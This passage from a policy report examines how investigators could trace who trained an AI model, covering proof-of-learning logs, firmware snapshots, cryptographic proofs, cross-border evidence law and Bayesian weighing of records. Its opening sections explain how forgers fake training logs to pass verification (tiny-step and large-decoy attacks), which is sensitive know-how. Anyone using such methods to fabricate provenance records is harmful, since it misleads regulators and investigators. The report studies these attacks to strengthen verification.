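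In this procedure the auditor repeats the entire run, which would cost roughly $800,000 to $1 million for Tavrin's model at the overheads Srivastava and colleagues measured. The real cost could be higher, because AI chips are much slower at higher precision and large models therefore do most of their calculations with 16 bits or fewer. Srivastava and colleagues also left training across many chips to future work, and every run that matters to export control uses many chips.

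### How forgers passed the test

Jia and colleagues had argued that forging a log would take at least as much computing as honest training. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) showed within months that it could take less. The forger has the final weights and makes up a series of checkpoints leading to them, each very close to the last. The forger then alters the training images in ways people can't see, until training on them barely changes the model's weights. When the verifier repeats a stretch of the training, the weights stay near the made-up checkpoint, so the log passes.

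The forged logs passed on two standard image collections and on part of a third. On the simplest collection, forgeries of 1,000 to 6,000 steps passed and were quicker to make than the honest log of 78,000 steps. The forger succeeded even with a slower chip and with images that the real trainer had never used.

The attack shows that someone who knows only the final model and the data can, with little computation, fabricate a sequence of training steps that leads to that model. It works only if the forger can alter data that the verifier hasn't seen. If the trainer must publish hashes of all its data before a dispute, the forger has to prepare every altered image in advance.

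*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which shares several authors with the original proposal, found that Zhang and colleagues' attack worked only if checkpoints were far apart and the tolerance was loose. The verifier normally chooses both the checkpoint spacing and the tolerance. But the paper also presented two attacks that need less computation and don't depend on those conditions.

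**Tiny steps.** The forger draws a straight line from random starting weights to the stolen model, logs closely spaced points on it as checkpoints, and logs a learning rate of almost zero. In the two-weight example, the log might go from (0.500, −0.200) to (0.503, −0.200). When the verifier repeats that stretch, the weights barely move from the first point, so they end 0.003 from the second, within the tolerance of 0.005. The forgery takes almost no computing, and it passed even when the verifier repeated every stretch. The verifier wrongly assumes that one fixed tolerance suits the whole run.

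A better rule ties the tolerance to the size of the move. In the honest example, the weights moved by 0.05 and the repeat missed by 0.0014, a small fraction of the move. In the forgery, the repeated move is close to zero, so a miss of 0.003 is far too large. Fang and colleagues found that this rule stopped the known attacks on the tolerance, but could not prove it would stop every future one.

**Large decoys.** If the verifier checks only the five largest changes to the model's weights in each pass through the data, the forger can do five stretches of real training at a high learning rate and fake everything else. The verifier never detected this in the paper's tests. The attack works because the largest changes don't have to be representative of the rest. A few random checks with a tight tolerance would probably expose the forgery, since most of the log is fake.

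Fang and colleagues also tried and failed to steer real training towards a stolen model's weights. In their tests, no single training image moved the forger's model closer to those weights. So someone who holds a log that passes strict checks very likely trained the model or got the log from whoever did.

Forgery matters for tracing mainly when somebody uses a false record as an alibi. A company with a lawfully rented cluster could claim to have trained a model that another company trained on smuggled chips. A forged log would support the claim, and fixing the tolerance would make that forgery much more expensive.

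### Whether the declared data is the real data

A trainer can also do the training and then lie about what went into it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents tests for catching such lies in a training transcript. The test that needs the least computation uses the fact that a language model predicts text slightly better just after training on it, an advantage that then fades. If the transcript is accurate, the model's predictions of the text listed for a given stretch of training should improve most at the first checkpoint after that stretch.

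A verifier only has to measure the model's errors on a sample of the text to run the test. With a 1% sample, the new tests cost about 1.3% of what the training did, or some $8,000 for Tavrin's run. On a model with 124 million weights, they exposed made-up checkpoints and a transcript stitched from two runs. They could even detect that the trainer had skipped 5% of the data it claimed to have used in one stretch of training.

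Choi and colleagues also require the trainer to hash the whole dataset and use the hash to generate the starting weights and the data order. Changing one character of the data changes both, so the trainer can't use the main trick in Zhang and colleagues' attack, which is to design data that pushes the model in a chosen direction at a chosen moment.

The tests are weaker at finding data that the trainer added secretly. A verifier can't test for text it doesn't know about, so it has to look for unusually large changes in the weights between checkpoints and repeat those parts of the training. A modest amount of extra data in a few parts of the run would escape detection. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning for their strongest models, but the method doesn't cover it because nobody knows its training data in advance. The verifier also needs the data, code and weights, and hardware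 that can repeat parts of the run. Few companies would give an outsider all that unless the check took place on a sealed cluster that both sides trusted.

In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* still listed scaling proof-of-learning and protecting it from attack as unsolved. The largest model in Choi and colleagues' main text has a billion weights, one-thirtieth the size of Tavrin's.

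### Snapshots that the chips log themselves

With all these methods, the trainer writes the record and can decide not to. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that the chips' firmware write part of the record. At random moments, the firmware would copy the part of the model in the chip's memory and compute a hash of it. The chip's owner would keep the copy. The hash would stay in protected memory on the chip, or the chip would sign it with its private key and send it to a server that the inspectors trust.

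Inspectors would later choose some chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the owner would have to supply the matching weights and a transcript that explains them. If the owner couldn't or wouldn't do so, Shavit would treat that as a sign of guilt.

If each chip saved one snapshot every ten days on average, Tavrin's run would leave about 1,000 snapshots across its 512 chips. About 13% of the chips would have none, but an inspector who examined any three chips would almost certainly find at least one snapshot.

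The hard part is knowing which chips to examine. Shavit calculated how many random inspections would give a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. For an owner with 100,000 H100s, inspectors would need about 60 a year to catch a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ calculations, but about 24,000 a year to catch one of 3.1 × 10²³, which is slightly smaller than Tavrin's. Like a customer check with a computing threshold, the scheme is much more practical for the very largest runs than for most others.

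When Shavit wrote, hundreds of thousands of chips without the necessary security features were already in use, and their owners could train on them. Shavit also found no simple way for firmware to distinguish training from other work, such as climate modelling, so some chips would need an exemption, and a sponsor could train on those. Later work on power readings and chip counters makes recognising training look easier now.

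The scheme doesn't directly address rented chips. It puts the duty on the chip's owner, but the owner of Tavrin's servers is a lessor that has never heard of Tavrin. To explain a hash, the lessor would have to ask the neocloud, which would ask the reseller, which would ask Ansel Data. These requests could be very useful to an investigator, because they would force each company to identify its customer. But they would work only if every contract in the chain required the tenant to keep a transcript and hand it over.

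*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines methods of this kind into six layers of checks, some on the chips, some outside them and some dependent on people. The methods include hardware-backed certificates of what a chip has run, partial repeats of the work, network taps and whistleblower programmes. Combining them makes sense because they fail for different reasons, so an engineer could still report someone who had broken into a chip's firmware.

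### Cryptographic proofs of training

A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof could replace the repeats. It lets the trainer show that a statement about a computation is true without revealing the private data behind it. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), for example, an accepted proof assures the auditor that a model with hidden weights reaches a stated result, such as a certain prediction error, on given text. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the trainer first proves that a hidden model was trained on a hidden dataset, then answers auditors' questions about either one with further proofs.

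These proofs take little computation to check but an extremely large amount to produce. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for a model with 10 million weights. At that rate, proving a run of 78,000 steps would take more than three years, and Tavrin's model is 3,000 times as large as the one in that example.

Proving how a model was fine-tuned is closer to practical. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. Each step took 17 to 31 seconds to prove, so 10,000 steps would take about two to four days. A laptop then checked the final proof in less than a fifth of a second.

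The most recent measurements are for running a model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that proving a workload on a model with 7 billion weights took 249 to 341 times as long as the plain computation. Tavrin's training used about $614,000 worth of chip time, so a proof that cost 249 times as much would come to about $153 million. That estimate is optimistic because, according to the survey, training is substantially harder to prove than use of a finished model. Training runs for longer, involves random choices, and each step depends on the one before.

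For now, a verifier of a large training run would have to rely on repeating parts of it, perhaps with hardware signatures. Better cryptography would mainly solve the confidentiality problem. It would not make the trainer easier to identify, since a proof is just as valid with the trainer's name removed.

### What a transcript shows about identity

A valid transcript shows that a computation took place and that somebody holds the record of it. The checkpoints, data order and settings do not show who ordered the run, who paid for it or who received the weights. If Tavrin sent a copy of the record to Ansel Data, the two-person company that signed for Tavrin's chips, Ansel could answer every challenge, supply every checkpoint and pass every repeat of the computation, so these tests would wrongly identify it as the company that trained the model.

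Additional records could connect the transcript to machines and companies:

| Addition | What it would establish | What Ansel could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer's signature | Someone with a particular key had the transcript | Who controls the key |
| Time stamp | The transcript existed by that date | Who made it |
| Hashes signed with the chips' keys | Which chips held those weights | Who was using the chips |
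| Signed statement from the provider | Which tenant had the chips at the time | Whom the tenant was working for |
| Tenant's signed statement of who directs, pays and receives the weights | A named party, and legal risk for a false answer | The truth, if it is willing to lie |

The chips' signatures would add the most, because they could supply the link between machines and a model that is missing in the Megaspeed case. An investigator would have that link if a chip in Johor had signed a hash of a checkpoint during training and the transcript led from that checkpoint to a published model. Developers often compress or fine-tune a model before release, so the transcript has to cover those changes too.

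A time stamp shows only the latest date a signature could have been made. To prove that the chips didn't sign earlier, the provider could send them a fresh random number to include in each signature, as in a location check. Someone who stole a chip's key could forge these signatures, just as they could fake a location check.

The provider's statement has the same limits as its customer checks, so even with a complete set of true statements, a third party could trace Tavrin's chain only as far as Ansel.

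The way a transcript is stored may reveal more than its contents. Tavrin's transcript would take up 210 terabytes, and someone has to pay for that storage and decide who can open the files. An investigator can ask Ansel where the files are, whose account they are in and who last used them. The training code may also contain employees' usernames or the names of internal servers. A careful sponsor would remove these, so their absence is weak evidence, but a name that matches Tavrin's staff would be a strong lead.

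### Runs that leave no transcript

A sponsor that wants to stay hidden has no reason to volunteer a training transcript. Developers save checkpoints so that they can restart after a hardware failure, but they can delete them when the run ends. Unless a rule requires a transcript, a missing one is not suspicious in itself, and no government, chip maker or large cloud company appears to have such a rule yet.

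The requirement would have to come from the hardware, as in Shavit's scheme, or from the provider's contract. The contract could require the tenant to deposit a hash of each checkpoint during the run. A hash takes 32 bytes, so the hashes of Tavrin's 500 checkpoints would take 16 kilobytes, and the provider would learn nothing about the weights from them. The tenant could deposit hashes of meaningless files, so the provider would also need the right to request a few checkpoints later and have an independent auditor repeat the training between them.

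The provider can also check the transcript against the bill. If Ansel paid for 512 chips for 21 days and its transcript accounts for 20, the missing day could easily have gone on tests and restarts. If the transcript accounts for only ten days, Ansel has to explain what the chips were doing for the other eleven. The comparison can reveal a second, undeclared run with no transcript, if somebody kept readings showing that the chips were busy.

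All of this has to be in place before the run starts, because a provider that asks for hashes afterwards can get only what the tenant chose to keep.

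## Getting records from another country

In most of the chains described so far, the job logs, tenant lists and signed statements about a training run belong to companies in South-East Asia, and the investigator who wants them may well be American.

Merrin, a hypothetical Singapore company, runs a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, for a reseller that rents the servers to tenants. A prosecutor at the US Justice Department suspects that one tenant trained a model for a sponsor in China, and that the reseller lied to the American supplier about who would use the servers. The prosecutor wants the tenant's contract, the bills, and records of who logged in or entered the building. The access records are in Johor, Merrin's bills are at its head office in Singapore, and the tenant's name may appear only in the reseller's files.

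The first step is to look for copies in the United States. The supplier has its emails with the reseller. If the reseller paid in dollars, a bank in New York probably handled the transfer. A US grand jury can demand these records without asking another government, but the records are unlikely to show who logged in at Johor.

### What the CLOUD Act covers

In 2016 a US appeals court ruled that warrants for customers' communications did not extend to data that Microsoft stored abroad. Congress settled the question in 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act, while the Supreme Court was still considering the case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*. The act added a section to the U.S. Code, *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, that requires a provider to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control",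 wherever it is stored.

Under US law, whether a company must produce records depends on whether it has "possession, custody or control" of them, not on where they are stored (Swire 2020, *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control*). Some US courts ask whether the company has a legal right to the records, and others ask whether it could get them in practice. An American parent would probably have to produce the files of a Malaysian subsidiary that it wholly owned and ran. The answer would be less certain if the parent held a 30 per cent stake and had no access to the subsidiary's systems.

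The Act does not give US courts power over every cloud company. Swire and Daskal, two specialists, write in an undated guide that it does not cover a European company operating exclusively outside the United States. It would not cover Merrin either if Merrin had no American office, customers or other business ties. If Merrin had some, a judge would decide whether they were substantial enough for the Act to apply. The Act also applies only to criminal investigations, so a journalist or a company suing a competitor cannot use it.

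For a provider that the Act does cover, the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* requires stronger justification for more sensitive data:

| Records | What the prosecutor needs | Examples from a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Basic customer details | A subpoena | Name, address, session times, assigned network addresses, source of payment |
| Other records that are not content | A court order, based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation | Job logs, traffic volumes |
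| Content | In practice, a warrant based on probable cause | Messages and probably stored code, training data and weights |

The source of payment, including any bank account number, is among the records that require the least justification to obtain. It may be more useful than the model's weights for tracing a sponsor. But in a nested tenancy, the prosecutor may need a new subpoena for each company in the chain.

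### Whether a data centre is a provider

The Act covers providers that let users send or receive electronic communications, and providers that offer computer storage or processing to the public over a network. A neocloud that rents chips to any suitable customer fits the second description well.

A bare-metal lessor is harder to classify. If it rents servers to many customers who reach them over its network, it is arguably selling processing to the public, even though the customers control the software. If it leases 64 machines to one neocloud and provides no network, it looks more like an equipment rental company.

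A colocation operator is the least likely to qualify, because its customers' own machines do the processing. The closest known ruling was made under a different law, on foreign intelligence. NCJA's *Privacy advocates dispute data center provision in wiretap bill* reports that in 2022 the US surveillance court sided with an unnamed company that had objected to taking part in surveillance. According to the article's sources, the judges found that a data-centre service fell outside the law's definition because it did not itself let users send or receive messages. The government redacted the details, so the ruling is weak guidance for a criminal case. Congress widened the intelligence law's definition in 2024 but did not change the CLOUD Act's definitions.

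That intelligence law, Section 702, allowed agencies to collect foreigners' communications without a separate court order for each target. It lapsed on 12 June 2026, although existing orders continue until they expire (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). In March, the surveillance court reportedly approved a year of collection. *EFF to Congress* (Guariglia, 2026) describes a push in November to renew the law. In any case, Section 702 is for gathering intelligence, so the prosecutor could not rely on it to get Merrin's invoices for a trial.

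An American colocation operator would still have to answer the prosecutor, because its leases and visitor logs are ordinary business records that a grand jury can subpoena whether or not the CLOUD Act applies. The definition affects which procedure the prosecutor must follow. Merrin's lack of US ties is a much bigger obstacle, because it could leave an American court with no power to order anything.

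### Objections based on foreign law

A provider may object that obeying a US order would break another country's law. The CLOUD Act created a specific way to raise this objection in court, but only against demands for content. The provider must reasonably believe that its customer is neither a US person nor a US resident, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the US. It normally has 14 days to file the objection, and must preserve the data while the court decides.

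Only two such agreements exist. Britain's took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024, according to Lawfare. *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act* (Daskal, 2026) describes talks with the EU and Canada as stalled. DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026) says events in 2026 froze the EU negotiations. A provider worried about Malaysian or Singaporean law would therefore have to rely on the courts' older approach to conflicts between countries' laws, which the Act left in place.

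The agreements mainly remove legal barriers. US law normally bars American providers from giving the content of a customer's messages directly to foreign police. Under the US-UK agreement, British police can request that content from the provider in a serious criminal case, and Britain removes its own barriers to American requests. But the agreement does not give US courts power over a British company with no US ties, so a similar agreement with Singapore might not be enough to compel Merrin to hand over records.

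### A treaty request to Malaysia

Mutual legal assistance means that one government asks another to use its own legal powers to obtain evidence. The United States and Malaysia have had a treaty for this since 2009. A request for Merrin's records in Johor would usually work like this:

1. The prosecutor describes the suspected crime, the evidence so far and the records needed, with dates, server numbers and account names.
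2. The Justice Department's Office of International Affairs checks the request and sends it to Malaysia's Attorney General's Chambers.
3. Malaysian lawyers check it against the treaty and their own law, and may ask for more detail.
4. Malaysian authorities use a court order or other legal power to obtain the records from Merrin's site.
5. They send the records to Washington, ideally with a certificate from the person responsible for them, so that a US court can accept them as business records.

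The bills in Singapore need a separate request. Singapore has no general legal-assistance treaty with the United States, but its law allows it to help a country that promises similar help in return.

*Untapping the Full Potential of CLOUD Act Agreements*, a policy brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2013 US estimate that foreign treaty requests to the United States took about ten months on average. That is only a rough guide to how quickly Malaysia would answer. *Deputy Assistant Attorney General Richard W. Downing Delivers Remarks*, a Justice Department speech, said that British investigators might wait months or longer for an American reply.

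Malaysia and Singapore also generally require dual criminality, which means the conduct must be a crime both there and in the country requesting the records. The offences need not have the same name. Officials ask whether the conduct would have been a crime if it had happened in their own country, so the prosecutor's chances of getting the records depend on what the evidence shows.

| Alleged conduct | Would it be a crime in Malaysia or Singapore? |
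|---|---|
| A Chinese company used chips in Johor remotely without the required US licence | Probably not, if nobody lied or broke local law |
| Somebody shipped the servers out of Malaysia without a permit | Yes in Malaysia, if the permit rule of July 2025 covered the chips |
| The reseller deceived a supplier about who would use the servers | Very likely in both, if the other elements of fraud or cheating are present |

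The request has to give facts that support the alleged crime, so the prosecutor cannot simply relabel an export case as a fraud case. Such treaties also commonly limit how the requesting country may use the evidence. If Malaysia supplied the records for a fraud case, the prosecutor might need its consent before using them to prove an export offence.

### What Singapore can investigate

Singapore controls strategic goods under a law aligned with multilateral export-control regimes. According to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls*, Singapore has no legal obligation to enforce another country's unilateral controls, such as the US rules on chips. It can punish people who move strategic goods without a permit, broker them without permission or make false declarations, as described in the ministry's *Transcript of Second Minister for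 Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng*.

Singapore also prosecutes fraud, and its server cases show how a fraud prosecution can produce evidence about a rental chain. Chua (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, reports that Li Ming allegedly told Super Micro that his company would hold the servers it bought and lease them to others. To test that statement, investigators would have to look for the leases and the tenants. Prosecutors have also added money-laundering charges, which give the police a reason to trace payments. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) reports that in November prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, with 41 counts of allegedly consenting to money laundering by two companies.

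The records the prosecutor could request from Singapore would therefore depend largely on what the reseller told the supplier. If the reseller promised to use all the servers itself, a list of outside tenants would be direct evidence that the promise was false. If it truthfully said it would rent them out, the tenants' names might be irrelevant to a fraud case. If the supplier never asked, there may be no false statement to investigate.

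The prosecutor can improve the request by sending Singapore the supplier's emails, which could give its police grounds to open their own case. The police could then use their powers to get the reseller's files, although they might not be able to share everything. Countries don't share evidence automatically. In April 2026, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said in *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls* that the United States had not approached it about Singapore companies or people involved in the previous month's Super Micro indictment.

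### European production orders

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, lets authorities in one member state order records directly from a provider established or represented in another. The provider normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency that threatens someone's life or safety. Salgado, Propp and Giacometti (2026) explain in *The EU’s E-Evidence Legal Framework* that prosecutors can order customer details themselves but need a judge's approval for content and most traffic data. For those data, the suspected crime must normally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. Providers can be fined up to 2% of worldwide turnover.

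An American prosecutor can't issue one of these orders. But if the reseller had also deceived a Dutch server supplier, Dutch authorities could open their own case and might be able to issue one. Merrin or the reseller would have to offer a covered service in the EU, such as data storage, and have a substantial connection to the EU. Colocation might not be covered. The Regulation excludes financial services, so the Dutch authorities would need another way to get bank records.

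The system is also incomplete. A companion directive requires providers to name a representative in the EU to receive orders, but in March 2026 the European Commission began proceedings against 22 member states that had not reported putting it fully into national law (ComplexDiscovery, 2026). Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) described significant gaps in many countries on the day the Regulation took effect. If a provider has not named a representative, the authorities may not know where to send an order.

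When an order conflicts with the law of a country outside the EU, the Regulation also requires the court to weigh both countries' interests and their connections to the case before deciding whether to uphold the order.

### Records held in China

If the Johor records lead to a sponsor in China, the prosecutor will want the sponsor's budgets, messages and any copy of the training logs. China's criminal-assistance law of 2018 and its Data Security Law of 2021 bar companies in China from giving evidence or locally stored data to foreign law-enforcement authorities without government approval. The United States and China have a legal-assistance agreement, but China can refuse requests it considers harmful to its sovereignty or security. It would very probably refuse to help with an American export-control case against a Chinese AI developer.

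In April 2026 China added rules against foreign measures that it considers an improper use of a country's law outside its own borders. White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* (2026) explains that the Ministry of Justice can identify such a measure and prohibit compliance with it, though companies can apply for an exemption. China could put a foreign company that helps carry out the measure on a list of "malicious entities". It could then freeze the company's assets in China or restrict its trade, and extend the penalties to affiliates the company controls. Chinese companies that suffer losses can also sue.

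Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) describes these rules as organising and selectively expanding tools China had developed since 2020. China has already issued its first blocking order against US sanctions, according to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026).

Merrin's logs are in Malaysia, so the ban on handing over data stored in China would not ordinarily cover them. But if Merrin also does business in China, it may hesitate to volunteer a Chinese tenant's records to an American prosecutor. A Malaysian court order would give it a better defence, since it could say it had obeyed local law.

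### Inspections, licences and supply

Because BIS controls chip exports, it can seek information without waiting for a criminal case. Its officials can inspect chips abroad if the host government agrees, as happened at Megaspeed in June 2025. Under a policy announced in October 2022, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can begin adding the company to its Unverified List, which places conditions on exports to it. After another 60 days, BIS can begin moving the company to the Entity List.

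An inspection mainly shows what hardware is present, so a licence condition would be more useful for finding a tenant. BIS could require Merrin, as a condition of the licence, to keep dated tenant lists and access logs and to provide copies on request. Merrin would still have to obey local privacy law, but it would have agreed to the duty before receiving its chips. The duty would extend to the reseller only if Merrin included it in their contract.

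If Merrin refuses to provide the records, BIS can deny it further licences, though that matters only while Merrin wants more chips.

The routes compare roughly as follows. Apart from the EU deadline, the speeds are estimates.

| Route | What it could reach | Speed | Use in a US court | Risk that logs disappear first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US subpoena or court order | Files controlled by a company under US jurisdiction | Days to weeks, if unchallenged | Usually straightforward | Low, if a preservation request comes first |
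| Treaty request to Malaysia | Merrin's records in Johor | Months, possibly over a year | Good, with certified records | High |
| Singapore fraud investigation | Merrin's and the reseller's files in Singapore | Quick for local police; months to share abroad | Good, if Singapore permits it | Moderate |
| EU production order | Covered services offered in the EU | 10 days after receipt | Needs lawful transfer to the US | Low, if the EU case begins early |
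| Request to China | The sponsor's own records | Unpredictable, if China agrees at all | Good, if China supplies certified records | Very high |
| BIS licence condition | Whatever Merrin agreed to keep | Days to weeks | Good as a lead; a witness or certificate may still be needed | Low, if agreed before the run |

### Preserving logs before they expire

Investigators use a preservation request to have a company keep existing records while they seek legal authority to see them. In the United States, a government agency can make one without going to court. A covered provider must keep the records for 90 days, and for another 90 if the agency renews the request. A European preservation order lasts 60 days while the authorities prepare a production order, and it can be extended by 30 days.

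Neither helps much with a company outside its jurisdiction. The prosecutor could ask Malaysian police to secure Merrin's records, or write to Merrin asking it to keep them voluntarily.

Login records are more likely to be lost than invoices or export records, many of which US rules require parties to keep for five years. By default, Amazon's cloud lets customers see 90 days of account activity. India requires system logs to be kept for 180 days and customer records for five years. Merrin might keep its login records for less than 90 days, so the prosecutor should ask immediately how long it keeps them.

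Suppose Merrin deletes login records after 90 days, and the prosecutor learns of the 20-day training run 60 days after it ended. The first day's records are already about 80 days old and will be deleted in about ten days. The last day's records will be deleted in 30. If the treaty request takes ten months and nobody preserves the logs, Malaysia will have no login records to send.

Even a 180-day hold, modelled on American practice, would be too short. If Merrin agreed to one on the fifth day, it would end nearly four months before a treaty reply that took 300 days. The prosecutor should ask Merrin to promise in writing to keep the records until Malaysia has dealt with the request.

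The request should specify the server numbers, accounts and dates, and cover backups, because a general request to keep "all relevant records" may not reach the engineer who controls automatic deletion. The reseller's files need a separate request, but sending it could warn the tenant. If the reseller may be part of the scheme, the prosecutor should secure Merrin's copies first.

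## Putting the records together: a worked case

A prosecutor who secures the logs in Johor and the files in Singapore will have records from several companies, none of which saw the whole chain. To identify the sponsor from them, the prosecutor must prove four links: these chips performed this run, this account ordered it, this company controlled the account, and this sponsor directed the run, paid for it or received the weights.

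| Link | Best record | Who holds it | How it can mislead or be missing | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| These chips performed this run | Checkpoint hashes signed by the chips; otherwise the job log and the serial numbers | Neocloud and server lessor | Nobody asked for hashes; somebody moved the serial-number stickers; a bare-metal tenant faked the readings | An auditor repeats part of the run; the chips, switched on, sign a challenge |
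| This account ordered it | Dated record of which tenant had which chips | Neocloud and reseller | One bulk account covers several customers; the log has expired | Matching chip-hours on the reseller's bill and its customer's invoice |
| This company controlled the account | List of administrators, with login and password-recovery details | Neocloud or reseller | The account is in a nominee's name; staff share a password | Company filings, bank signatories, the administrators' employers |
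| This sponsor directed the run, paid for it or received the weights | Instructions to the engineers; origin of the payment; destination of the checkpoints | Developer; banks; network and storage companies | The money passes through one more company; the sponsor collects the weights later | A comparison of the three, which come from different holders |

Each link adds doubt to the finding. If an investigator is 90% sure of each of the four links, assuming the earlier ones hold, the whole finding is only about 66% certain (0.9⁴). Better evidence about the chips can't make up for a weak record of who paid.

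### Tavrin's run, seen from outside

Suppose an anonymous account publishes a model with 30 billion weights, and a regulator wants to know who trained it. Tavrin did, using 512 chips through Ansel Data, a reseller and a neocloud. The regulator's investigator doesn't know that, but has a tip about the data centre and a list of five companies, including Tavrin, that were building models of this kind. Assume, generously, that every company in the chain hands over its records.

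The lessor's list identifies 64 servers, and the neocloud's job log shows all 512 chips busy for 20 days. On the last day, 60 gigabytes left the site, which is the right size for a model with 30 billion weights. Many other models would fit these records equally well. But this neocloud, unusually, made its tenants deposit a hash of every checkpoint. The last hash matches the published file, and the tenant deposited it six weeks before the file appeared, so the tenant already had the model.

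The tenant could still have trained the model elsewhere and copied it in. To check, the investigator obtains two consecutive checkpoints and the data used between them, and an auditor repeats that part of the training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests doing this in a data centre that both sides trust. If the result matches the later checkpoint, the evidence for the first link is about as strong as it can be.

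The job log lists only the reseller's account. The reseller's allocation record assigns the 64 servers to Ansel, and its invoice to Ansel is for 258,048 chip-hours, the same figure the neocloud billed. The neocloud calculated its figure separately, so the match is good evidence that the two documents describe the same chips. It is weaker evidence that Ansel was the customer, because the reseller could have added that name afterwards.

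For the third link, Ansel controlled the account in law because its director signed the contract. In practice, an engineer who is not one of Ansel's two employees controlled it as the administrator, who could add users and start or stop jobs.

Three records connect Tavrin to the run at this stage. The reseller's customer file lists a technical contact who has the same name as a Tavrin engineer. The administrator account is registered under that name too. The weights went to a storage company in the city where Tavrin has its office.

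### How the evidence combines

An investigator can give each record a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the record would be to turn up if Tavrin was the sponsor than if it wasn't. The ratios below are illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured them for computing records.

With five companies and no reason yet to prefer one, the odds for Tavrin start at 1 to 4, or 20%. Suppose the customer file favours Tavrin by a factor of 3, the administrator account by 5 and the storage city by 2. If the three are independent, the investigator multiplies them:

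1/4 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 7.5

Odds of 7.5 to 1 are a probability of about 88%.

*Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) states that the starting odds must come from information separate from the evidence. If Tavrin was on the list of five only because it was in the same city as the storage company, the investigator has already used that fact and can't count it again as evidence.

Suppose we then learn that the reseller and the neocloud both took the engineer's name from the same scanned identity card. The two records are now largely one piece of evidence. If we count only the stronger one, the odds are 1/4 × 5 × 2, or 2.5 to 1, and the probability falls to about 71%.

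The card is also false, although the investigator doesn't know it yet. Once the investigator finds out, neither record supports the claim in the way it seemed to. The storage city is the only evidence left, and the probability drops to 33%. The forged card doesn't clear Tavrin, because Ansel may have made it to get a real engineer through the reseller's checks, but the investigator now needs better evidence.

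Counting only the stronger record is cautious but can discard real evidence. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), a paper on how language models combine reports, gives a standard formula for how much correlated sources should count. If the errors of k sources follow a normal distribution with equal spread and have correlation ρ, the sources count as k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. Two sources with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.3. Nobody knows the correlation between a reseller's file and a neocloud's account list, so the investigator has to ask how much of the second record would still hold if the first were false. Logins from Tavrin's office network, for example, would not depend on the identity card and could count separately.

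Treating related evidence as independent can also understate its strength. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) gives the example of assessing whether a DNA sample was of Samoan origin. Multiplying the factors for the separate genetic markers gave 163, while an exact calculation that allowed for links between the markers gave 302.

Forensic scientists handle such cases with Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows run from each cause to the evidence it would produce. *Forensic Science and How Statistics Can Help It* (2023) explains how to calculate likelihood ratios from them. Even a rough sketch would help with Tavrin, because arrows from one identity card to two records would show that the records aren't independent and that their likelihood ratios shouldn't simply be multiplied.

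### Four rival explanations

The calculation compares Tavrin only with the other four companies, but the records could have other explanations.

Only the reseller's files connect the job to Ansel, so the reseller could have trained the model itself and invented a customer. The best test is evidence from outside the reseller. Ansel's bank records show that Tavrin sent Ansel $650,000 two days before Ansel paid its $645,000 bill. If the reseller had invented the customer, the money would probably have come from the reseller or one of its other companies.

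Or Ansel might have been an honest customer whose login somebody stole. That is hard to believe, because Ansel was paying for 512 chips and would soon have noticed somebody else's job running on all of them, yet it made no complaint and paid in full. Theft would be more plausible if the customer had 10,000 chips, since 512 would be only about 5% of its capacity. In that case, the investigator would look for logins from unfamiliar devices, a disputed invoice, and weights sent to an address the customer had never used.

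If Tavrin shared the cost in a joint venture with a second company that also received the weights, both would be sponsors, and the finding would be incomplete rather than wrong. The starting odds assumed that exactly one of the five companies was responsible, so evidence implicating a second company would wrongly lower the odds that Tavrin was a sponsor. It is safer to test each company separately and to look for a cost-sharing agreement, a second payer or a second copy of the weights.

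The last possibility is that someone planted the records to blame Tavrin.

### When somebody plants the evidence

Planted evidence has misled experts before. In February 2018, malware known as Olympic Destroyer shut down display monitors and Wi-Fi at the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, and took the website offline so that visitors couldn't print tickets. Within days, research teams had blamed China, Russia and North Korea. *The Olympic False Flag* (2018), by the security company Kaspersky, describes what looked like proof to its researchers. Traces of the tools used to build the malware exactly matched those of Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea, and matched no other known file.

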